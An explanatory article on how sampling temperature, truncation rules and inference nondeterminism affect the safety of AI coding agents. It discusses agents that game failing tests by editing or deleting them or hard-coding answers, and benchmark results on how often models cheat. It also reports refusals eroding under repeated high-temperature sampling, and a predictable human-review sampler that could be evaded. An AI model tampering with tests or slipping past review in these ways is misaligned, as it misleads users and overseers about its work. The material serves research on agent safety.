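# Sampling temperature and exploration as safety settings for AI agents

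## Where randomness enters an agent's decisions

Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model writes one short piece of text at a time. For each piece, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and ordinary software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely continuation, while a high temperature gives unlikely ones more of a chance.

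When models only wrote prose, a bad random sample produced a clumsy sentence. In an AI agent, the model also acts, by running commands and editing files, so a sample can affect somebody's code. People who build agents therefore need to know whether reducing the randomness makes them safer.

### From scores to tokens

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the software stores it as an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary, which can run to more than a hundred thousand entries. At every step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each entry. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and this is where temperature comes in. In the version that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out, the probability of token *i*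 is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

where $u_i$ is the token's logit, $T$ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the logits go in unchanged. A smaller $T$ stretches the gaps between them, and the exponential turns a wider gap into more lopsided odds. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes their order, so cooling (lowering the temperature) can't move the second-ranked token into first place.

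Suppose a coding agent fixing a bug is about to output the name of the folder it will open. The table gives invented logits for four candidate tokens, which make up the whole vocabulary in this example.

| Candidate token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src` (the program's code) | 5 | 87.9% | 70.2% | 52.3% |
| `tests` (the checks on that code) | 4 | 11.9% | 25.8% | 31.7% |
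| `docs` (the manual) | 2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| `§` (a stray character) | 0 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 4.3% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding. It may not produce the most probable complete command or paragraph, because the most probable next token can lead to continuations that are all fairly improbable. Finding the most probable long text is computationally infeasible.

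Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced repetitive loops when they searched for high-probability text and gibberish when they sampled from its full distribution. They blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, that together are sampled often enough to derail a passage.

Truncation rules cut that tail off before the draw. The three common ones differ in where they cut:

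- Top-k keeps the *k* likeliest tokens.
- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1 again. With the table's numbers at temperature 1, top-k with *k* = 2, top-p with *p* = 0.9 and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 all keep only `src` and `tests`. At temperature 2, top-k still keeps only those two, but top-p and min-p also keep `docs`. Top-p keeps it because it now takes all three tokens to reach 90%, and min-p keeps it because its probability has risen from 3.5% to 11.7%, more than a tenth of the top token's 52.3%.

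That growth depends on whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, points out that temperature never changes which tokens top-k keeps, but does change which tokens top-p and min-p keep if the software applies temperature first. Several widely used inference programs do this, but llama.cpp truncates first by default, so the same settings can give different behaviour on different software.

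The difference is very large with a real vocabulary. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens each rule kept when temperature was applied first. When temperature increased from 1 to 2, the median rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000 for top-p at 0.9, and from 1 to 14 for min-p at 0.1.

These rules are a limited safeguard because they remove improbable tokens, and a harmful choice may be probable. In the table, `tests` survives every rule at every temperature shown, and at temperature 1 the rescaling raises its probability from 25.8% to 26.9%. Opening the tests folder is usually innocent, since a programmer would want to read the failing test, but it is also the first step towards changing that test.

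### From tokens to actions

An agent turns text into action through a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives a prompt and writes either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs commands. The surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a final message, which can be hundreds of commands later.

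Each new prompt normally begins with the whole previous prompt and adds to it, so a token drawn early remains part of the input for every later draw. Any changes the resulting command made to the files also remain. The full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found the exact token at which two runs of an agent diverged. They ran the same model twice on the same task, adding a feature to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code, which a reader would take to mean the same thing. The first run then searched one specific file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the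 right place and succeeded.

Both runs were at temperature 0. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests can shift the scores slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Lowering the temperature did delay the divergence. For one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in trajectories that run to thousands of tokens.

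A single stray token, such as an odd character or a broken quotation mark, can make a shell command unreadable to the harness. Roush and colleagues gave an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-9B 100 real software issues to fix. With top-p sampling, it resolved 36 at temperature 1, one at temperature 1.5 and none at temperature 2, where its commands became garbled within a few turns because the higher temperature let in junk tokens. With a stricter rule, whose set of candidate tokens does not grow with temperature, it resolved 51 at temperature 2.

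Garbled commands are easy to notice because the attempt breaks down. The Paginator case is a harder safety problem because both runs issued sensible-looking commands, and nothing at token 94 indicated that one of them was a mistake.

### The agent and the failing test

Suppose an agent is asked to make a failing test pass. The test expects a function to return 29 as the number of days in February 2024, but the function returns 28. The agent can add the leap-year rule to the function, hard-code 29 for 2024, or edit the test to expect 28. All three make the test pass, but only the first gives the user a function that works for every leap year.

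Hard-coding the answer and editing the test are both specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many papers call it reward hacking. A standard example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over and left it on the table. An exploit is a particular shortcut of this kind.

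*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, has separate names for the two exploits in the February example. "Test-oracle tampering" is any change to whatever judges correctness (tests, expected outputs, skip markers), and "visible-test overfitting" is writing code to suit the particular tests the agent can see. Programmers also encounter test-oracle tampering outside the laboratory. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file".

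Comparing the test files before and after reveals an edited test, but it misses hard-coding, which leaves those files unchanged. Hard-coding can be exposed with a held-out test, one the agent never saw. For example, when given 2028, the function returns 28 again.

Some cases sit in between. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes for 2024 and 2028 but fails for 1900. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, puts such partial rules in a separate category, "heuristic solutions". It counts them as undesirable but not as blatant reward hacking, partly because a partial rule may be the best an agent can manage on a hard problem.

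Krakovna and colleagues also explain why searching harder can produce worse results. When a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed, so the weaker one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. An agent's builders partly control how much it searches.

### Where builders set exploration

Exploration means trying actions other than the one currently judged best. Builders set it in three places.

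The first place randomness enters is within a single attempt, through temperature and the truncation rule, where the model's provider still offers those settings. They affect each draw without changing the model. With the same logits, an agent that has a 12% chance of opening `tests` at temperature 0.5 has a 26% chance at temperature 1.

Builders also choose how many attempts to draw and how to pick among them. They may run the agent ten times on the February bug and keep the attempt that a scorer ranks highest, a method called best-of-n. By drawing more attempts, a builder can explore a great deal even at a low temperature. A scorer is whatever ranks or accepts candidates, and for code it is often the test suite. If the scorer runs the tests as the agent left them, an attempt that edited the test gets the same score as a real repair.

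Training is the third place where randomness enters. In reinforcement learning, the model generates trajectories called rollouts, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure makes highly graded behaviour more probable. Randomness determines which actions are ever graded. If a rollout happens to hard-code the 29 and gets full marks, training raises the logits that led to it. Unlike the effects of the other settings, this change is permanent. The temperature in the finished product only rescales logits that training has already changed, so an agent running at temperature 0 still carries the results of exploration during training.

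### The case for cooling, and the worry about it

The intuitive case for low temperature is that developers train their models to behave well, so good behaviour should be the most likely output and bad behaviour should be among the less likely outputs, which low temperature suppresses. *What is LLM Temperature?*, an IBM explainer (Noble, 2024), suggests low temperatures for tasks that need precision, and Mistral AI's documentation associates them with deterministic, accurate output. Neither source discusses safety, though it is easy to assume that accurate output is also safe.

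Two studies provide evidence for that step, at least in chat. *SafeChain* (2025), a study of models that reason at length before answering, reports that a safety score for one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p and top-k made no significant difference. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests seven models on harmful requests that they refuse under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, the models still refused about 92% of the time on average. But when each request was sampled ten times, 14.5% to 38% of the requests, depending on the model and benchmark, produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

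The second result covers only requests where the greedy answer was already safe, so added randomness could only reduce the number of refusals. It excludes requests where the greedy answer was harmful but a random draw might have refused.

Those cases motivate the opposing worry, that the most likely action may itself be the bad one. Suppose the top two logits in the table were swapped, so that `tests` had 5 and `src` had 4, and that this agent opened the tests to change them. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would then raise the chance of the bad step from 70.2% to 87.9%, and greedy decoding would make it certain.

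*ImpossibleBench* suggests that some real agents are in that position. Its tasks contain tests that contradict the written instructions, and the agent is told to follow the instructions, so any pass means that it cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks, drawn from real software projects, and on 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming puzzles. The conditions were artificial, since no honest solution could pass and the agent got several tries with feedback. A 76% rate over whole attempts also doesn't prove that greedy decoding would cheat on any given task. Still, the same model usually cheated on the first set and rarely on the second, so lowering the temperature would probably affect the two differently.

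## What temperature does to the probability of a bad action

Whether a lower temperature makes an agent safer depends on how likely the bad action already was. The softmax formula gives the exact size of the effect for a single choice, but the answer changes because an agent makes hundreds of choices on one task and companies run many copies of the same agent.

### One choice between two actions

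Suppose that a single token decides whether the agent on the February bug repairs the function or edits the test. Both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax formula, so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves the odds of the bad action:

$$\frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}}} = e^{(u_{\text{bad}} - u_{\text{good}})/T}$$

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is the gap between the two logits divided by $T$, so the odds at temperature $T$ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. Setting $T$ to 0.5 squares the odds, and setting it to 2 takes their square root.

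An action with a 2% probability at $T = 1$ has odds of 1 to 49. The odds become 1 to 2,401 (about 0.04%) at $T = 0.5$ and 1 to 7 (12.5%) at $T = 2$.

| Bad action at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 30.8% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| 85% | 97.0% | 76.1% | 70.4% |

Lowering the temperature cuts the risk almost fiftyfold in the first row and increases it in the last. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that resembles the last row, with a cheating rate of 85.0% at temperature 1 and 96.3% under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for such a model, because in a choice between two actions, the probability of the bad one only falls toward 50%, however high $T$ goes.

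The rule applies to the probability at one particular choice, which an average over many tasks can hide. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of cheating on one task in forty and never cheats on the rest. Its average is 2%, the same as in the first row of the table. At $T = 0.5$ the 80% becomes 94%, so the average rises to 2.4% instead of falling almost to zero.

### More than two actions

With more options, the log-odds rule still holds between any two of them, but the probability of each one now depends on all the others. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes temperature as raising every probability to a power and rescaling. With the power written as $\beta = 1/T$, the new probability of action $i$ is

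$$p_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

Cooling slightly from $T = 1$ means increasing $\beta$ slightly from 1. Differentiating the logarithm of $p_i(\beta)$ at that point gives

$$\frac{d \ln p_i(\beta)}{d\beta}\bigg|_{\beta=1} = \ln p_i - \sum_j p_j \ln p_j = \ln p_i + H$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, in units called nats because the logarithms are natural ones. The action becomes likelier when $\ln p_i + H$ is positive, which is the same as saying

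$$p_i > e^{-H}$$

The quantity $e^{H}$ works as an effective number of options. Slightly lowering the temperature makes an action more likely if its probability is already above $1/e^{H}$, the share it would have in an even split among that many options. If ten actions are equally likely, $e^{H}$ is ten and the threshold is one tenth.

That threshold can be very low. For example, an agent might have 17 ways to begin an honest repair, each with a probability of 5%, and a 15% probability of editing the test instead. The threshold is then 5.9%, so the exploit is above it and every honest option is below it, even though honest work has a total probability of 85%. At $T = 0.5$ the exploit's probability rises to 35%, and greedy decoding picks it every time.

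The condition applies only to slight cooling. As the temperature falls further, the distribution narrows and the threshold rises until only the top option is above it. For example, an agent at $T = 1$ might give an honest action a probability of 45%, an exploit 35%, and each of twenty stray options 1%. The exploit's probability first rises to 38% at $T = 0.8$, because it gains some of the probability that the stray options lose, then falls to 22% at $T = 0.2$ and zero under greedy decoding. A builder who tested only one lower temperature would therefore conclude that cooling made this agent worse if they chose 0.8 and better if they chose 0.2.

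*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that every token keeps some probability at any temperature above zero. Lowering the temperature makes a rare action rarer but doesn't by itself rule it out, and the small chance at each step adds up over a long task.

### Small risks over many steps

If an agent has probability $p$ of a bad action at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one bad action in $n$ steps is

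$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a bad action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad action in 200 steps is about 18%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.005%.

This is the best case for a low temperature. If each step is a choice between two actions, lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ cuts the probability of a bad action at each step from 0.1% to about one in a million, and the risk over 200 steps from 18% to 0.02%. At $T = 1.5$, the risk is 1% per step and 86% over 200 steps.

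An agent's steps aren't independent, since it may be prone to tamper throughout one task and never on another. If the same 0.1% average came from a 1% risk per step on a tenth of tasks, only 8.7% of trajectories would contain a bad action. Boole's inequality, which doesn't require independence, limits the trajectory risk to at most the sum of the step risks, here 20%. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) applies it to a model copying a long string of bits. The copy will probably be perfect as long as the error rate times the length is far below one, and a higher temperature raises the error rate.

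A single step can also undo the benefit of lowering the temperature at all the others. Suppose that 199 steps each carry a 0.1% risk, and that at the remaining step, after a test fails for the third time, the agent has an 85% chance of editing the test. The trajectory risk is 88% at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the risk at the ordinary steps almost disappears, but the agent becomes more likely to edit the test, and the trajectory risk rises to 97%. At $T = 1.5$ the agent is less likely to edit the test, but the added risk at the ordinary steps again brings the total to 97%. No temperature makes this agent safe, and its builder would do better to change what happens after the third failure.

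### Cooling tokens is not the same as sharpening trajectories

The log-odds rule can't be applied to whole trajectories to predict the tampering rate at $T = 0.5$ from the rate measured at $T = 1$, even if every task is identical.

Suppose that at $T = 1$ the agent has a 70% chance of opening the tests folder and, once there, a 60% chance of editing the test, so it tampers in 42% of trajectories. Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ changes each choice separately, raising the 70% to 84% and the 60% to 69%, so the tampering rate rises to 58%. Applying the rule directly to the 42% would wrongly predict a fall to 34%. Under greedy decoding the tampering rate is 100%, because each step towards the exploit is the most likely choice, even though most trajectories at $T = 1$ are honest.

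Raising the probability of each complete text to a power and then rescaling sharpens the distribution over whole trajectories. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the result the power distribution. An exponent of 2 corresponds to $T = 0.5$. They prove that sampling from the power distribution is not equivalent to temperature sampling, and describe the belief that the two are equivalent as a common misconception.

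Choosing the most likely token at each step can lead to a different behaviour than choosing the most likely complete text. Suppose the first token commits the agent either to an honest repair, with probability 0.6, or to an exploit, with probability 0.4. The repair can continue in ten equally likely ways, so each complete honest text has probability 0.06. The exploit has only one continuation, so its complete text has probability 0.4 and is the most likely one.

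| Method | Honest repair | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling at T = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Cooling each token to T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Squaring whole-text probabilities | 18% | 82% |

Cooling the first token compares $0.6^2 = 0.36$ with $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the honest option remains more likely. Cooling the second token changes nothing, because the ten honest continuations are equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives the honest continuations a total of $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$, which is less than 0.16, so honesty becomes the less likely option. Karan and Du describe this as the difference between an exponent of sums and a sum of exponents. Token cooling adds up the probabilities of all the futures that follow a token and then applies the power, while the power distribution applies the power to each future before adding.

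*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the difference comes from rescaling. Token cooling rescales the probabilities at every step. In the example, squaring the ten continuation probabilities of 0.1 gives numbers that add up to only 0.1, and dividing by that total multiplies the probability of each honest text by ten. This exactly offsets the loss from squaring probabilities that are spread over ten continuations. The power distribution rescales only once, by the same constant for every text, so the honest branch's loss is not offset.

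Karan and Du also give a general condition under which the two methods favour different branches. If there are two branches, the honest one has ten continuations and the exponent is 2, this happens whenever the exploit's first token has a probability between about 24% and 50%. The example assumes that there are more ways to write a proper leap-year rule than to hard-code 29, which seems plausible for that bug. On another task there might be one obvious repair and a dozen ways to tamper, and token cooling would then be the method that favoured tampering.

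Sampling from the power distribution can improve accuracy, which gives builders a reason to use it. Exact sampling is impractical, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly picking a random point in a draft, regenerating everything after that point, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its likelihood. On 500 math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a low temperature and 74.8% with their method, which they estimate generates about nine times as many tokens. The problems have known answers and no tests the model could edit, so there was little chance that favoring more probable text would also favor exploits.

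### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

As the Paginator runs showed, greedy decoding can still give different outputs, because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

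The same request can produce different outputs depending on how many requests other users send at the same time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this variation to batch size. A server processes requests in batches, which vary in size with how busy it is, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Many engineers instead blame parallel hardware, on the theory that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. The paper rejects this explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip with the same data gives results that are identical down to the last bit.

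To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With replacement software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacement software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

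*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how close two logits must be for rounding to change which token ranks first. It compared 32,640 token choices made by a small Qwen model alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, and in all of them the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. In a choice between two tokens, that means a split no wider than about 51 to 49. Rounding would not make a bad action with a 2% probability the top choice, because its logit is 3.9 below its rival's. Even in the coarsest number format, all but the most extreme rounding differences were no more than about a tenth of that gap.

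Rounding can still lead to a bad action indirectly. If it changes which of two nearly tied, harmless phrasings the model picks, as in the Paginator case, an exploit may become the top choice at a later step.

More precise arithmetic also makes output more consistent. On one type of chip, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in the common bfloat16 format, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in 32-bit, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same pattern for whole answers. Across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest under greedy decoding had a standard deviation of up to 9% in bfloat16 and almost none in 32-bit.

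A quick check for repeatability can be misleading. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the same model was perfectly repeatable on texts of 512 tokens but not on texts of 256, because of how the software handled those sizes.

Even perfect arithmetic would not guarantee that an agent repeats its actions if the files, web pages or clock had changed between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates this variation from the random draw of tokens, and adds that the draw is itself repeatable. The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run at temperature 1 with a fixed seed produces the same tokens again if everything else matches. Builders who need to replay an incident should record the seed, the prompt and the tool outputs, whatever temperature they use.

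### Why copies fail together

Making an agent more repeatable has a drawback when there are many copies of it, because they become more likely to fail together. Suppose that 100 copies work on the same bug and each has a 2% chance of editing the test. If they act independently, about two will edit it. If they always act alike, there is a 98% chance that none will and a 2% chance that all 100 will. The average rate is 2% in both cases, but having a second copy check the first one's work is a strong safeguard when the copies act independently and useless when they always act alike.

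Real copies fall between these extremes, and the log-odds rule explains why lowering the temperature makes them act more alike. Suppose two kinds of bug are equally common, and at $T = 1$ the chance of an exploit is 20% on one and 80% on the other. Two copies that draw their tokens independently will still tend to fail on the same bugs, with a correlation of 0.36 between their failures. At $T = 0.5$ the two rates become 6% and 94%. The average is still 50%, but the correlation rises to 0.78, and under greedy decoding it is 1.

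Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using questions that each had one right and one wrong answer. They converted the correlation $\rho$ between errors into an effective number of independent forecasters among $N$ copies:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

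| Temperature | Error correlation | Ten copies are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 61.9% |

Between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy barely changes, but the correlation $\rho$ between copies changes a lot, so checking only accuracy would miss this. Adding copies doesn't help much, because as $N$ grows, the effective number of independent copies approaches $1/\rho$, which is below two even at temperature 1.

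Some designs for reliable agents assume that errors are statistically independent across model calls. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which has several calls vote on each step, justifies this assumption by using different random seeds and temperatures. Different seeds do make the draws independent, but the draws still come from the same logits. In Begin and colleagues' results, the correlation was above 0.5 at temperature 1, and they consider temperature a contributor rather than the main cause. Preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, had a larger effect, raising the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of 8-billion-parameter models.

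Mixing different models helps more than raising one model's temperature. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same one, but 0.40 is still well above zero. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in simulated financial trading and found that the more capable pairs behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company.

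Copies can also coordinate by accident through something in their prompts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four and had each choose whether to participate, with a target participation rate of one third. The agents could not communicate. When each had its own random identifier, the groups behaved roughly as independent agents would. When all four saw the same identifier, the average participation rate stayed the same, but 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. Independent choices would be expected to produce 19% and 22%. The models were in effect treating the identifier as a number and participating if it was low enough. Telling them to choose at random and independently reduced unanimity only to 61% and 69%.

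The same habit can make a safety check predictable. Ezaki and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to send a random 1% of customer requests to human review. In one batch of 1,008 requests, it selected 17, or 1.7%, and all 17 were among the 18 with the lowest identifiers. Someone who knew this pattern and could choose a request's identifier could avoid review. When the researchers attached a random number to each request, GPT-6 Sol and three other models followed that number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases.

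## How randomness affects reliability and the variety of solutions

Raising the temperature makes copies of an agent act less alike, but each copy may also finish less of its work. Too much randomness garbles an agent's commands, and too little can leave it repeating itself. A builder who changes the temperature for safety reasons can therefore only use a limited range, which depends on the model and the truncation rule.

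### When randomness breaks the agent

To find the upper end of that range, Roush and colleagues tried seven sampling rules on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. An agent resolves an issue only if its patch passes the project's tests. Besides top-k, top-p and min-p, they tried sampling from the whole vocabulary and three newer rules:

- Top-H adds tokens in order of probability until the entropy of the kept set reaches a chosen fraction of the full distribution's entropy, here 40%.
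- P-less keeps every token that is at least as probable as the chance that two independent draws would match.
- Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within *n* standard deviations of the highest logit, with *n* = 1 here.

The table shows how many of 100 issues an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B resolved. The last two columns show the median number of tokens each rule kept per step, which Roush and colleagues counted while ten models wrote long stories.

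| Rule | Resolved, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Tokens kept, T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 34 | 0 | 0 | all | all |
| Top-k (50) | 37 | 3 | 0 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 36 | 1 | 0 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Top-H (0.4) | 33 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Min-p (0.1) | 35 | 50 | 16 | 1 | 14 |
| P-less | 33 | 49 | 50 | 1 | 21 |
| Top-nσ (1) | 36 | 45 | 51 | 1 | 1 |

At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule hardly mattered. At temperature 2, agents using four of the seven rules resolved no issues, while those using top-nσ resolved about half. Roush and colleagues then tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 model on 100 new issues. At temperature 2, the three models resolved 46%, 53% and 62% of the issues with top-nσ, and again resolved none with top-p.

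In the first set, top-nσ and P-less did better at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, possibly because some agents at temperature 1 ran out of steps before submitting a patch. The gain mostly disappeared on the fresh issues, where the smallest model resolved 46% at both temperatures. These results show that agents can run at a high temperature with little loss in performance under a strict rule, but not that a high temperature helps.

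The token counts explain most of the pattern. Min-p at 0.1 keeps a token only if its logit is within $T \ln 10$ of the top one. That margin is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2, so min-p keeps more tokens as the temperature rises. Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature scales the logits' standard deviation and the gaps between logits by the same factor.

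P-less kept slightly more tokens than min-p in the stories but did far better with agents. This may be because it is much stricter when one token is much more likely than the rest. If the top token has a probability of 90%, P-less would keep another token only if its probability were at least 81%, while min-p would require only 9%.

Top-k fails for a different reason. It keeps the same number of tokens at every temperature, but a higher temperature makes the wrong ones more likely. Suppose the correct next character of a command leads 49 other tokens by 10 logits each. Those 49 have a combined probability of 0.2% at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 2, and a command contains many such characters. At temperature 1.5, top-k agents averaged 15 unreadable commands per attempt, top-p agents 6.6, and top-nσ agents 0.08.

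Another test confirms that agents need some steps to have no variety. Roush and colleagues modified top-nσ to always keep at least two tokens. In fiction, this nearly eliminated repetitive loops at temperature 2. But coding agents got worse, because they could also pick the second token where they had to type an exact command. They resolved 42% of issues at temperature 1.5 and 22% at temperature 2.

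The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of randomness in different models. An agent built on Gemma-4-31B resolved 49% to 55% of issues at temperature 1.5 under every rule. When that model wrote stories at the same temperature, top-p still kept a median of one token per step. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps its distribution peaked, but did not test this.

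By keeping an agent competent at high temperatures, a strict rule also keeps it able to tamper with tests, which an agent that garbles its commands can rarely do. These scores don't measure that effect on safety. In the folder example, top-nσ keeps `src` and `tests` at every temperature, and the chance of opening `tests` rises from 27% at temperature 1 to 38% at temperature 2. The agent takes its second choice more often, which is good if that choice is an unusual repair and bad if it is an exploit. Roush and colleagues did not measure which of these their agents chose.

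### Truncating before or after temperature

If high temperatures harm text by letting in junk tokens, removing those tokens before applying temperature (truncating first) should prevent the harm. Roush and colleagues tested this on four models writing long fiction, with another language model scoring the text from 1 to 10. In the usual order, with temperature first, the score for the truncation method min-p fell from 4.6 at temperature 1 to 2.6 at temperature 2 and 1.1 at temperature 3. With truncation first, it stayed at 4.6 at all three temperatures. Truncating first also restored the scores for P-less and Top-H.

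Top-p recovered only partly at temperature 2, from 1.0 to 2.7, compared with 4.7 at temperature 1. Although its median set at temperature 1 had two tokens, some sets were much larger, and the average in the story-writing runs was 73. When probability is spread over many tokens, top-p has to include very unlikely ones to reach 90%. Truncating before applying temperature keeps these junk tokens, and the high temperature then makes them more likely.

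The order of truncation and temperature also mattered on tasks with fixed scoring rules, such as turning a web page into a table. At temperature 2, min-p scored 25% with truncation first and 15% with temperature first. These were writing tasks, so the size of the benefit for coding agents is unknown. Still, anyone reporting an agent's results should give the truncation rule and the order along with the temperature.

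### When too little randomness causes loops

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can get stuck in loops at low temperatures. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, looped in 30% of its answers. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4%. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

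If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, the two would loop equally often. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to errors in learning, and describe two ways these errors cause loops.

In one of them, the useful next step is hard to identify but a useless one is easy. Suppose the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell which of five onward steps is correct, the best it can do is split the 0.7 evenly, giving each step 0.14. Going back is now the most likely single action, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. In general, if the easy action has probability $p$ and the model can't distinguish among $n$ hard ones, greedy decoding picks the easy one whenever

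$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The other way involves much smaller errors. A model may slightly favour the same one of several equally good options each time the choice comes up, so greedy decoding keeps retrying a failed route. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a simple network of paths, where it could restart after a dead end. It reached the goal 44% of the time under greedy decoding and about 99% of the time at the higher temperatures they tested.

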